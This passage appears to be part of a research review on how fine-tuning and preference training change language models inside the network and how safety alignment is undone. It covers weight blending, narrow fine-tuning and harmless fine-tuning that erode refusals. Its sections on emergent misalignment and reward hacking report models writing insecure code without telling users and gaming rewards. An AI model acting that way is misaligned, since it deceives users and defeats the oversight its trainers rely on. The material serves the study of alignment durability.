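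Better demonstrations may offer limited protection against reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in tasks that encourage it. In later work on AI systems that design alignment training themselves, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Some evidence suggests that improvements in a model's safety behavior might not last through later training on other tasks, even harmless ones. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models released by Li and colleagues and continued SFT on ordinary requests, using answers written by the original Qwen3-32B model. The model trained only on demonstrations lost up to 88% of its improvement in the email-agent tests, while the one trained on the documents first lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single training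 run, and the experiment used only SFT, so it doesn't show how much either model would have lost in a long run of reinforcement learning.

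## Measurements inside the network

De la Fuente and Conmy found that further SFT can undo most of a safety improvement, so the training that produced the improvement may have changed little inside the network. Behavioral tests can't settle this, because a model that no longer does something may still be able to do it. Researchers therefore also compare the network itself before and after training.

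Researchers can compare weights or activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the temporary values the network computes for a particular text. A language model has a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds its result to a long list of activations, and the final layer uses that list to predict the next token.

### How many weights change

The simplest measure is the share of weights that have the same value before and after a training stage. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculated this share for models whose developers had released the weights from both before and after the stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while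 SFT left 6% to 15%. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO changed about 5% of the weights and nearly doubled the chat score.

The training method turned out to matter less than the text the model trained on:

| Training | Was the text close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations (Llama 3.1 8B) | No | 6.8% |
| SFT on the model's own answers, filtered (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Yes | 91.2% |
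| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | No | 7.7% |
| DPO (Tülu 3 8B) | Yes | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | Yes | 86.0% |

If a model already gives a text high probability, it needs little adjustment to make the text more probable. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT models generalized better when they were trained on solutions similar to what they would have written themselves. The KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed. In a pair of reinforcement learning runs, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

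A weight counted as "unchanged" may still have changed slightly during training, because these models store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can be stored only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller changes disappear when the developer saves the model. Preference training may also use a lower learning rate than SFT, as it did in *Value Drifts*, so some of the difference between the stages may come from changes too small to record.

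Nearly all layers had a similar share of changed weights, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the models from the first runs, and more than 90% of their weights matched. The other weights evidently didn't need to change, but identifying them required a full training run.

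### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's abilities, which a count of changed weights doesn't show. They used small models whose abilities they could specify. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in strings, with far more practice on *a* than on *b*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s, as before, and adding one.

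They looked for this shortcut with two tools. The first was pruning, which means deleting neurons (the small units that make up much of each layer) and checking what the model can still do. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to report the number of *a*'s, and its accuracy on the new task fell. The second tool was a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a piece of information from the activations. Probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model, although its answers no longer gave that number.

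Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around the old ability. Further training on the original task also restored the ability faster than a comparison model could learn it.

The result depended on what the model had learned before and on the learning rate. When pretraining had included a lot of practice with *b*, the model mostly used that ability and avoided the shortcut, unless the shortcut worked in every training example. The researchers tried fine-tuning at learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than the pretraining average. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on the shortcut made the old count harder to read from the activations. OLMo 2's SFT rate, 30 times below its peak pretraining rate, falls between the two, so the toy-model results don't show how superficial the change is in a real assistant.

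A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, but probes could still detect twists in the activations, especially after training at the lower learning rate. However, a model has to recognize a twist to follow a story that contains one, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model would write one. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests has to recognize them, so training is unlikely to have removed the information it needs to do that.

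Other work broadly supports the idea that fine-tuning adjusts existing abilities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several such studies, some of which found that fine-tuning mostly affects the upper layers or strengthens mechanisms the model already has. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found that changes after reinforcement learning and DPO were spread evenly across the layers.

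### Routing around toxic text

Preference optimization can also leave an old ability in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model from OpenAI, write less toxic text. The experiment involved no SFT.

To find the parts of the network that produce toxic text, the researchers first trained a linear probe on a large set of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of new comments correctly. Each neuron in the network has one set of weights that determines when it responds and another that determines what it adds to the activations. The researchers searched for neurons whose additions resembled the pattern the probe had learned. Several added patterns that made insults or obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of these patterns from the activations lowered the model's average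 toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the pattern contributed to toxic output.

DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but the toxic neurons were still there. Lee and colleagues compared the network's weights before and after DPO using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 for every set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons. These neurons responded less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations away from the values that triggered them.

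Almost all of those changes averaged less than 0.00001, so most would count as no change by Mukherjee and colleagues' standard. A large share of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence that training did not change the model's behavior.

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by editing a few weights so that the toxic neurons activated more easily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original value, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that they would in normal use. The DPO model wrote much less toxic text even when given prompts chosen to elicit it, and the old behavior returned only after a deliberate edit. Whether a retained component brings back the old behavior depends on what is later done to the model, and only testing the model's behavior can measure that.

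The wrapper in the counting models was in a few neurons, while DPO's detour in GPT-2 was spread across many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may explain the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning, without it, can make large local changes. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that removing the penalty hardly affected how many weights changed, which gives this idea little support, but they didn't test whether it affected where the changes were. The counting and GPT-2 experiments also used different models, tasks and data, so it would be premature to conclude that SFT makes local changes and preference training makes distributed ones.

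### Sparse features before and after SFT

Probes find only what researchers already know to look for. A sparse autoencoder offers a broader view. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i,\qquad \text{with most } z_i=0$$

Each pattern $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i$ measures how active it is. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while a feature is more likely to correspond to one recognizable thing, such as an apology or a bullet point. Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them.

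Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this tool to Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers. He fine-tuned separate copies on four kinds of data and compared each with the original on held-out examples, using a dictionary of about 262,000 features that Google had fitted to the original model. Gemma 3 1B IT is already an assistant, so the experiment measures the effect of additional SFT and not the step from base model to assistant. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training, where lower numbers mean more change:

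| Training data | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

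A similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and 0.557 to about 56 degrees. Chopra concludes that the activations look stable while the features underneath them change considerably, especially in the late layers. The training set for tool calls had only 50 examples, compared with 2,000 for each of the others, which could explain why it changed the features least.

Part of the contrast may come from the tool, which sets a feature's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and training moves a feature from 1.02 to 0.98, the activations have barely changed but the feature is recorded as zero. The dictionary was also fitted to the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

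Chopra claims that safety training works on earlier layers than other training does. To find where features switched on or off, he identified the main directions in which SFT had moved the activations and picked out those that disrupted unusually many features. For the refusal data, he counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The corresponding counts were 10 and 20 for mathematics, 10 and 10 for logical relations, and 10 and 50 for tool calls.

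These totals are less informative than they look because the method lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction. The refusal totals therefore represent three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity scores, however, refusal data changed the features most at layer 22, as did the other three kinds of data. Only 2 of the 30 features at layer 7 concerned safety, and none of the 10 at layer 22 did. These results from one small model are a reason to study the early layers further, but they don't establish that safety training has its own pattern of effects across layers.

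Training also seemed to have side effects. Features related to programming made up 5 of the 20 switched features at layer 22 after mathematics training, and 4 of 10 after training on logical relations, though neither dataset involved programming. A language model assigned these labels from short descriptions, so the "programming" label might partly reflect a response to structured text.

### Traces of narrow training

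Activations can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models, some their own and some from other researchers, that had been fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as to give risky financial advice or state false facts about baking as true. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts, computed the difference between their activations at the middle layer, and averaged it across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

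The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the differences into words, those from the financial model produced "stocks", "options" and terms related to "investing". When they added the difference back to a model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases when given these results and five chances to question the models, but in only 39% without the results, even with 50 chances.

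Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward baking in every context. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, often when only 10% was added. In one Llama model, though, this also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instill.

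When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary chat training, the broad SFT that turns a base model into an assistant, they found little or no trace. Training on a broader specialty, such as a subject area for models that handle images, left weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning did. Chat training does change behavior, but its data are varied, so there is probably no single topic to show up in the average.

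This matters for experiments that use narrow fine-tuning as a stand-in for a developer's full SFT stage. A narrowly fine-tuned model may carry a strong, constant bias that a real assistant lacks, so a method that detects the bias may fail on the real assistant. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the intended behavior.

### The first tokens of an answer

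Another way to locate the effects of training is by position in the answer. The measure is the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model, computed separately for each token. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Both models are given the same preceding text, and the formula compares their predictions for the next token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives the first a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is about 0.02.

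In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the next-token predictions of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For both models, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment. It fits how the chat models refuse, since Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests.

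Training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only its opening, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might change only the opening. People who write demonstrations would rarely start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse, so SFT data contains no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one.

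The measurement compares base models with fully trained ones, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF. Part of the pattern may be unrelated to safety, since Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to ordinary questions.

Qi and colleagues tested more SFT with different demonstrations as a remedy. They continued training Llama 2's chat version on 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. To preserve its other behavior, they mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own answers. The divergence on later tokens of harmful answers rose substantially, while the model's win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallow alignment therefore depends at least partly on which situations the demonstrations include, and is not an unavoidable result of the SFT loss.

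*SAVeR²* (2026) takes a newer approach to depth, training models to reason about safety before they answer. It reports a divergence that stays high throughout the output on safety data but remains low on general data. But a high divergence shows only that the two models predict different words. A model that only learned a new way of phrasing harmful answers would also score high, so researchers also need to test the model's behavior.

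*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The divergence between the models before and after this training is still concentrated early in the response, but it is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. With this design, a safe answer doesn't require a large change at every token, as long as the early decision is sound and the rest of the answer follows it.

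## Undoing alignment through the weights

After DPO had made GPT-2 less toxic, Lee and colleagues reversed the effect by editing a few weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo its training in other ways. The simplest is to use the base weights, if the developer has published them, as the Allen Institute has for Olmo 3. This removes everything post-training added, including the habit of answering questions. Another way is to blend the finished model with an earlier version of itself. A third is to train the model further, which requires no earlier version. Many users fine-tune models for their own tasks, and this can undo earlier training by accident. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only as a fully trained model, but in 2025 a researcher trained it further so that it continued text much like a base model.

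Restoring the base weights reveals nothing about post-training, because it would reverse any change. Blending weights, however, tests whether a training stage leaves a difference that can be separated and scaled, and further training tests how well the result lasts.

### Blending two versions of a model

If preference training adds something to the SFT-only model, it might be possible to add half as much, or twice as much. For the ideal result of RLHF this is exactly right, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved. Dividing the ideal model's probability for an answer by the SFT-only model's leaves only the factor exp(reward/$\beta$), apart from rescaling, and raising that factor to a power $\lambda$ has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$:

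$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the SFT-only model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the preference-trained one. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, $\lambda=2$ turns the $\beta=1$ column into the $\beta=0.5$ column without retraining. With $\lambda=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, the same as for $\beta=2$.

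No one can compute this over all possible answers, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Each model gives every possible next token a score, and the blend adds $\lambda$ times the trained model's score to $1-\lambda$ times the SFT-only model's. Suppose the first word of a reply is either "Sure" or "Sorry", and the probability of "Sorry" is 20% under the SFT-only model and 95% under the trained model. An equal blend ($\lambda=0.5$) gives "Sorry" a probability of 69%, and $\lambda=2$ gives it 99.9%. This method is an approximation because it ignores how the choice of a word affects the rest of the answer.

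To test this, they trained a summarizing model on the Reddit data with $\beta=0.1$, blended it with its SFT-only version, and compared the blends with models retrained at penalties from 0.2 to 0.01. With a larger language model as the judge, the blends and retrained models performed similarly, even when $\lambda$ was well above 1. Some blends with $\lambda$ above 1 beat the original model, which suggests that its penalty had been too strong.

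They also blended the SFT-only and DPO versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. When a user asked how to make a fake credit card, the SFT-only model began to explain. At $\lambda=1/6$ the blend's answer included a disclaimer about not condoning crime but still gave an overview, and at $\lambda=1$ it advised against the idea and warned of the consequences. At $\lambda=10$ the warning became garbled. Similarly, a model, trained to rewrite lists of arguments without adding anything, invented material when $\lambda$ was low and less at $\lambda=2$, but at $\lambda=5$ it copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence.

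Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. A developer can avoid this by averaging the two sets of weights, but Liu and colleagues found that averaging performed worse than blending the outputs. A developer can also train a single model toward the blend. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and shortened its output by about 55% without lowering its performance.

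Preference training therefore looks removable, but only by someone who has both the SFT-only model and the preference-trained one. Removing all of it leaves the SFT-only model, which is still an assistant. No matching theorem exists for SFT, which has no reward to scale, although the same blending can be tried with a base model in place of the SFT-only one. $\lambda$ scales everything the model learned in preference training. In the Zephyr example, caution and fluency changed together because the difference between the two models includes whatever the preference data rewarded, even behavior that was rewarded by mistake.

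### Whether pretraining pulls a model back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model behaves like a stretched spring. They call this elasticity and divide it into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of text. Rebound is a post-trained model's tendency to return toward that distribution when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the further post-training had moved it.

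Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did when they measured tasks in bits. It involves a large pretraining dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$, a small alignment dataset $\mathcal{D}_2$ and an even smaller set of new data $\mathcal{D}_3$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\gg 1,\quad l=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\ll 1$$

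The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of new data grows, the effect on the alignment data is about $k$ times the effect on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues interpret both effects as losses.

Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million, so that $k$ is 10,000, and take the constant factor to be 1. If training on the new data raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, it raises the loss on alignment text by 0.1 bits per token. A 200-token answer from the alignment data becomes about a million times less likely, while a pretraining passage of the same length becomes about 0.1% less likely.

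The theorem assumes, however, that one model compresses all three datasets together, as if they were shuffled, whereas developers train on them in sequence. If the data were shuffled with $k=10{,}000$, the alignment data would be one token in 10,000 and would hardly affect the model. Real SFT has a large effect despite its small size because it comes after pretraining, and any later data have the same advantage over SFT. The order of training might therefore explain why alignment is fragile, whatever the size of the pretraining set.

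The result also depends on how the datasets overlap. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, and that the datasets' distributions are independent of each other. They name this as the main limitation of the theory. Suppose instead that the datasets have no text in common, with a million pretraining texts, 1,000 alignment texts and 100 new ones. Adding the new texts lowers each older dataset's share by the same proportion, about 0.01%, so the larger one has no advantage.

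The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The paper defines its normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher rate should be better, but it then treats a higher rate as worse. Under the paper's definition, the theorem implies that the new data improves the compression of both older datasets.

The experiments matter more than the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on three kinds of demonstration and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training back toward an earlier version produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202 for one pair of Llama 2 7B versions) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss could also be lower only because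 the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

To test for rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had received more pretraining. The TinyLlama comparisons covered 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

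These results have other possible explanations. A model with a higher score has further to fall, and larger models tend to learn faster from any data. The second dataset taught the opposite behavior, so a falling score may reflect learning from the new examples rather than a return to pretrained behavior. In some runs the second dataset was at least as large as the first, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers saw the same pattern when they reversed the order for film reviews and trained on negative ones first, so its cause is evidently not specific to good behavior.

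### Two forces during fine-tuning

A later theory drops the shuffled pile and follows the model through single training steps. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start with an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest case the answer is a single token, and training on one token does not spill over to the scores of others (mathematically, the kernel that describes such spillover is the identity matrix). One step of SFT with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the score by approximately

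$$\Delta S=\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(a-b)\cdot p\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is acceptable, $b$ is its distribution when the answer is unacceptable, and $p$ is the distribution in the training data. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on whether the data look more like the model's acceptable answers or its unacceptable ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model. The sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten answers.

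The factor $S(1-S)$ acts as a gate. Suppose the driving force is zero and the unacceptable answers are spread equally over ten tokens. The table gives the change in the score, divided by the learning rate, for a model that always refuses in the same way and for one with ten equally likely refusals:

| Probability of an acceptable answer, $S$ | Gate, $S(1-S)$ | Change with one refusal | Change with ten refusals |
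|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.141 | −0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.080 | −0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.010 | −0.001 |

At a score of 0.9, the score of the model with one refusal falls about 11 times as fast. Huang and colleagues also conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are easier to reverse. This is true of the force in the brackets, but the gate has the opposite effect. In this example, the score of the model at 0.99 initially falls much more slowly than that of the model at 0.7.

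The rebound force arises because each SFT step lowers a token's score in proportion to the probability the model already gives that token. Despite its name, the force does not point toward the base model, which does not appear in the formula. If the training data are the model's own answers, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force and nothing changes on average. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which researchers mixed in a model's own answers to preserve its other behavior.

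Huang and colleagues couldn't measure either force in a full-size model, so they tested whether models behave as the theory predicts. They taught base models from the Llama and Gemma families to refuse harmful requests, using four sets of refusals that ranged from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. When they compared models at the same level of safety, later training eroded the less varied refusals faster. This also happened when the later training used instructions unrelated to safety, which is better evidence than a test with opposing examples. Developers may therefore be able to make refusals last longer by varying them in their demonstrations.

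### What remains after the behavior has reverted

The same experiments show that a model can regain its old behavior without returning to its old state. Huang and colleagues trained models toward one behavior for different lengths of time, then toward the opposite behavior until the score returned to its starting value, and then toward the first behavior again. Models that had trained longer on the first behavior relearned it faster. This held for refusals, positive and negative film reviews, and misaligned advice.

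A score measures how often a model gives acceptable answers, not which ones it gives, so two models with the same score and the same gate can learn at different speeds. For example, two models might both refuse 40% of the time, but the first spreads its refusals equally over ten sentences, while the second has been trained before and uses one of the ten for 80% of its refusals. If new training data contain only that sentence, the driving force from the acceptable answers is 0.1 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. Subtracting the acceptable answers' part of the rebound force leaves 0.06 and 0.54, so the second model learns about nine times as fast if unacceptable answers contribute almost nothing.

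Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace in Gemma 2 2B by measuring how probable the first set of training answers still was after the score had returned to its starting level. If the model had been reset, these probabilities would match the base model's. In one run on safety data, the average log probability per token was −1.376 in the base model. After reversal, it was −1.152 in the model with the shortest first stage and −1.041 in the model with the longest. The latter is 0.335 higher than in the base model, which makes a 20-token answer about 800 times as likely.

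Part of the difference may come from the second stage. Its data contained answers to similar requests or came from the same kind of review, so it could also have made the first set of answers more probable. Models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage. Training a model only on the second dataset would help separate these effects. The faster relearning is harder to dismiss, and a pull toward pretraining can't explain it alone. It means that two models with the same safety test results may differ in how much training it takes to change them.

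### Losing refusals by accident

Developers often fine-tune an assistant for a new task with no intention of changing its safety behavior. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied why. They took two released assistants, and versions of each with additional safety training, and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. These are the percentages of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. "LoRA" is a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights:

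| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
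| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Additional safety training initially brought the rate to zero but gave little protection afterwards. In three of the four cases, the model with extra training was less safe after 100 examples than the one without it. The added demonstrations were explicit refusals, so the rebound that Huang and colleagues describe from narrow data could have contributed.

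These figures need some caution because the training also damaged other abilities. The original Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its results are therefore hard to attribute to a loss of safety alone. The original Qwen model is better evidence of a loss of safety, since its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples while its rate of unsafe answers rose by 56 points.

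Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. They trained more gently and used a different set of harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals, but the size of the effect depends on how the model is trained and tested.

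### Explanations and defenses

One explanation is that a few unusual examples cause the problem because their updates conflict with what the model learned in safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to choose the harmless examples with the least conflict. The rate of unsafe answers in the original Llama model fell from 76% to 53% with one method and to 67% with the other, so conflicting examples account for only part of the problem.

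They propose instead that fine-tuning disturbs the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. To locate the disturbance, they measured how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals had fallen in the middle layers but risen about elevenfold in part of the last layer, compared with only 1.2-fold there for answers to science questions. They also translated each layer's activations into words and found that refusal words still gained strength through the network, but words that begin a compliant answer overtook them.

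In a further test, they copied the activations of the safe model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last layer's activations almost directly determine the next token, so copying them would transfer most of the difference wherever in the network it arose. The surviving refusal signal in the earlier layers is more informative and fits the finding that safety training mainly changes the first tokens of an answer.

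Repair was easy, as expected if the recognition survives. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most scores on general tests barely changed, although one reading test score fell by nearly 11 points in one case. However, a model that refused every request would also have a 0% rate of unsafe answers, and multiple-choice tests would probably not detect this overcaution.

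Preventing the loss of alignment is harder than repairing it. LoRA helped most in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, but it protected less with more data. They also tried an optimizer that looks for solutions where small weight changes have little effect. It lowered the original Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers from 64% to 33% after 100 examples, but after 5,000 examples the rate was 60%, about the same as with ordinary training.

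Bach and colleagues changed the data instead. For each training example they computed the size of the gradient, which is large when the desired answer differs greatly from what the model would write. Training only on examples of middling size limited the damage:

| Model | Before | Random examples | Examples with large gradients | Examples with middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
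| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

In a longer test, a smaller Qwen model learned four tasks in a row. It gave unsafe answers 16.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 11.8% after training on randomly selected examples, and 6.0% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients lowered this to 3.0%, but the model learned the tasks slightly less well. The method needs no safety data, though it requires computing gradients for many examples that the developer then discards.

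Many of the examples with large gradients called for a short answer, such as a category label, where an assistant would normally write several sentences. Training on them moved the model's output closer to the pretrained model's and further from the original assistant's. After training on these examples, Qwen had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the original assistant, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 after training on examples with middling gradients. This is some of the better evidence for a return toward pretraining, because the data was not designed to teach unsafe behavior. However, the return was partial. Even with large gradients, the Llama model's output stayed much closer to the original assistant's (0.14) than to the pretrained model's (0.51).

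### Emergent misalignment and its repair

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior can have wider effects than fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, could become misaligned on unrelated questions. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that the training examples make a different character more likely.

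Huang and colleagues tested how lasting this is. They trained models on deliberately bad advice and then on good advice, and measured how often the models gave misaligned answers to 44 test prompts. The rate dropped steeply within a few steps of training on good advice, however long the models had been trained on bad advice. They cite Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), who also restored such models quickly.

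A quick repair helps a developer who notices the problem, but like other reversals, it does not fully remove the effects of the earlier training. The repaired models became misaligned again faster if they had been trained longer on bad advice. With only 44 prompts, the measurements are noisy, and in one run the trace in the probabilities did not grow steadily with the length of that training. Good and bad behavior were both easy to reverse in these experiments. This makes it less likely that base models have a special tendency toward misalignment, and more likely that any behavior learned from a small amount of recent fine-tuning is easy to displace.

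### Whether the later stages make alignment last longer

There is little evidence on whether a fully trained model keeps its behavior better than an SFT-only model, though one might expect it to because it has had more training. A direct test would align two copies of one base model, one with SFT alone and the other with SFT and preference training, and then give both the same further training from the same level of safety. Huang and colleagues used only SFT to align their models. Ji and colleagues tried DPO in some runs, but to reverse the behavior rather than teach it. Guo and colleagues started with fully trained assistants, so the refusals those assistants lost show that the later stages of training don't prevent reversal, but not whether an SFT-only model would have lost its refusals sooner.

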